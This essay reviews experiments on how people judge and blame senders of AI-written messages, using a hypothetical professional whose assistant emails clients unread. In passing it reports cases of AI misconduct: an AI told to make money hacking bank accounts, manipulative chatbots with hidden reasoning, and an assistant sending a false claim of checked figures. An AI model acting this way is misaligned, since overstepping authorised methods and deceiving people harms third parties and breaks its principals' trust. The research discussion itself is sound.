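Apologies also lose some of their practical effect when AI helps write them. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, summarise an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less likely to forgive the sender. The effect was milder if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. Lim and colleagues found much the same for an imaginary company that apologised for a data breach with ChatGPT's help. Apparently customers want somebody at the company to have thought about what happened, as well as an admission and a refund. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study by Liu and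 colleagues in which people sending condolences seemed less warm if AI had helped.

People object much less to AI help when the task isn't personal. Claessens, Veitch and Everett ran five preregistered studies with 3,649 British participants for *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the University of Guelph's account of the paper, people tolerated AI help with computer code or a daily schedule but judged it harshly in love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

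The amount of AI help also matters at work. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals versions of a congratulatory email written with low, medium or high AI assistance. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83 percent considered a supervisor sincere when AI assistance was low, compared with 40 to 52 percent when it was high. Ratings of professionalism fell less, from 95 percent to between 69 and 73 percent.

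Maya's message is more like a delivery notice than a wedding vow. A client who learned that an AI had drafted "You will have the corrected report by Friday" would probably not think much less of her, though having an AI draft "I'm sorry about the delay" would be riskier. Even if the client did think less of her, they might still rely on the date. Khadpe and colleagues mention studies in which arguments labelled as AI-generated persuaded people as well as human ones did, even though people trusted the source less.

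### When nobody mentions AI

Real messages seldom come with a label saying whether AI wrote them. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex: a friend's thanks, an application to be a nanny, a job application or feedback from a colleague. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written every word, others that Alex had generated the whole email with AI and changed nothing, and a third group that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about how Alex wrote it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

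| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

Participants judged Alex very differently depending on whether they knew that Alex or AI had written the email (a gap of 1.69 standard deviations). Those who were told nothing about who wrote it judged Alex just as they would a person who had certainly written it. Even those who knew that it could be either responded as if the chance of AI were about 19 percent. Yet 46 percent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. In an article for the University of Michigan, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people, some of whom read an emailed apology. Again, most didn't consider that AI might have written the message.

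The participants answered in November 2024, and readers may have become more suspicious since assistants began sending email by themselves. If they haven't, a client who gets the message that Maya never read will almost certainly take it as hers. A spokesperson needs to be accepted as one, and the client hasn't accepted the assistant in that role because they haven't noticed that it is speaking for her.

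The results also suggest that Maya has a reason to keep her assistant secret. She may lose some goodwill if she labels it openly, but if she doesn't, she loses none unless the client finds out. People say they disapprove of such secrecy, but how strongly depends on how they are asked. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked 477 people in Britain how acceptable they found both open and secret use of AI tools that alter text, voice or video. On a five-point scale, open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72. In a second study, 765 Americans each considered either open or secret use, but not both, and the difference shrank to about three points out of 100, which could be chance. People seem to mind secrecy mainly when asked to compare it with openness.

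### One's own use and other people's

The professionals in Cardon and Coman's study rated their own use of AI much the same whether it was light or heavy, but they rated supervisors lower for heavy use. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon says this is because people assume they read through their own AI-written emails and make sure the text sounds like them, but imagine that a manager didn't take the time.

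If that is right, people excuse themselves by saying that they read the text, and reading a ghostwritten text is what makes it the signer's own. They may just overestimate how carefully they read. Maya would say that she had checked an email she only glanced at, and would suspect that her boss had not opened his.

Purcell and colleagues found the opposite about acceptability. Americans who considered other people's use rated it 57.6 out of 100, and those who considered their own rated it 52.9. They also expected others to use the tools far more than they would themselves (71 against 40 out of 100). Their expectations of their own use closely followed what they thought acceptable, while their expectations of others' use were largely unrelated to it. The two findings may be compatible, since Purcell and colleagues asked in 2023 about people in general, and many participants had no plans to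 use such tools. Someone can accept strangers using AI and still resent a boss who uses it to write a two-line message of congratulation.

The studies also disagree about how common people think AI use is. Purcell and colleagues say their participants overestimated other people's use, because the participants expected others to use the tools more than they would themselves. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42 percent of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, which is less than the share of participants who had done so in the previous two weeks. They thought their friends and close colleagues did it even less.

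### Blame for a harmful message

In the largest study of blame for AI-written text, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. They read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin wrote the post without AI, used a standard language model, or used one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table compares each use of AI with writing the post without it. (A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.)

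| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18.5 points lower | No clear difference | 11.4 points higher | 13.2 points higher |
| United States | 24.7 points lower | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| China | 11.8 points lower | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

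So using AI never clearly reduced Robin's blame, and in Britain it increased the blame. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," wrote one American. Training the model on Robin's own writing restored most of the lost credit, which suggests that people might also credit someone for the good things her clone says. Draxler and colleagues found that personalisation didn't affect how strongly writers felt that a text was theirs, but they told everyone that the model was personalised, so they were comparing writers who had a personalised model with writers who only believed they had one.

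Robin skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment didn't measure how much a careful reading would have reduced the blame. Participants also had nobody but Robin to blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged both a user and an AI. The user tells the AI to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI did more to cause the harm.

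Like Maya's "keep my clients happy", the user's instruction sets an innocent goal and leaves the method open. People may blame users less for what they never saw, but the result could also arise because hacking is much worse than a false sentence about a spreadsheet, or because participants could blame the AI.

Some people blame the company. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, 13 participants held the model responsible in a scenario about hidden reasoning, 11 the company and 2 the user. The user in that scenario was the victim, whereas Maya's assistant would have misled somebody else. But people sometimes blame victims too. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) thought that people in the scenarios should have understood the AI's limits, switched to another model or walked away, though some blamed the programmer.

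If jurors assign a third of the fault to Maya's assistant, Maya or the company that built it has to take on that third, or the client won't be compensated for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment that compares how mock jurors allocate fault before and after the AI is removed as an option.

None of these experiments compares users who read a false message before it went out, users who skimmed it, and users who never opened it. The mock-juror study uses a psychological theory, the Path Model of Blame, that suggests what such an experiment might find. According to the theory, when someone causes harm unintentionally, people consider whether she had an obligation to prevent it and whether she could have. If Maya reads "I checked the figures on Monday" and knows that she didn't, she can easily stop the message. If she never sees it, she can prevent the harm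 only by supervising the assistant better, and people may disagree about how much supervision she owed the client.

### Assistants and clones

It is hard to find experiments on how people respond to messages that an assistant sent by itself or that a clone spoke. In nearly all studies of messages, a person still sends the words.

In the qualitative study *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), participants discussed AI clones of managers and said they would trust a clone largely because they already trusted the manager. They thought it mattered more when a clone fully replaced the manager in a small meeting or one-to-one conversation, and they worried about not knowing where the manager ended and the clone began. *Social Media Clones* (2025), also qualitative, uses a workbook of designs to examine clones that socialise online for their owners. Neither study measured whom people would blame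 if a clone said something false.

An audience that accepts a spokesperson relies on the principal, so one would hope that its trust in the spokesperson comes from its trust in the principal. But if workers can't tell which sentences come from their manager, they don't know which ones the manager will stand behind.

### Observed blame and fair blame

Most of these studies measured warmth, sincerity or trust. A reader can think John was lazy but still think he apologised, and can later remind him that he admitted the fault. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) mentions AI-assisted messages from teachers to parents, in which the teacher speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment. A parent may find such a message cold and still believe it gives the school's view. To learn whether audiences accept the arrangement, researchers would have to ask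 whether the sender said what is in the message, whether she has to keep any promise it contains, and whether she may disown it.

Imaginary messages may also exaggerate some reactions. Participants have no history with John and Alex and can't call them to ask what they meant. The label draws attention to the AI, and participants have little other information. Maya's client, by contrast, may have worked with her for ten years and care mostly about whether the report arrives. But it is easy to forgive an invented event, so a client who has had to cancel a board meeting may blame Maya far more than a survey would predict.

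The one study described here that used live conversation had a different result. Hohenstein and Jung's student participants trusted their partner more on the app with suggested replies than on the app without them, even when the conversation failed. But they knew only that they could use the suggestions themselves, not that their partner had. The two apps may also have differed in other ways that affected trust. In a later study that Zhu and Molnar cite, Hohenstein and colleagues found that people thought worse of partners they suspected of sending suggested replies.

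Better experiments still wouldn't show whom it is fair to blame. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI deserve less credit for good results but no less blame for bad ones. The American and Chinese answers about Robin and the standard model fit this argument well. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, but that doesn't show that a careless blogger deserves more blame in Britain than in the United States. The operators at Three Mile Island took nearly all the blame despite known faults in the equipment, and a survey that agreed with that verdict wouldn't have made it fair. Similarly, even if most people blamed Maya's assistant, that wouldn't make it able to owe the client anything.

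People's expectations can still change what a sender takes on. If clients came to expect routine messages to go out unread, Maya's name at the bottom of an email would no longer indicate that she had read it. She would mislead fewer people by sending emails she hadn't read, but clients would also have less reason to plan a board meeting around the "Friday" in one of them.
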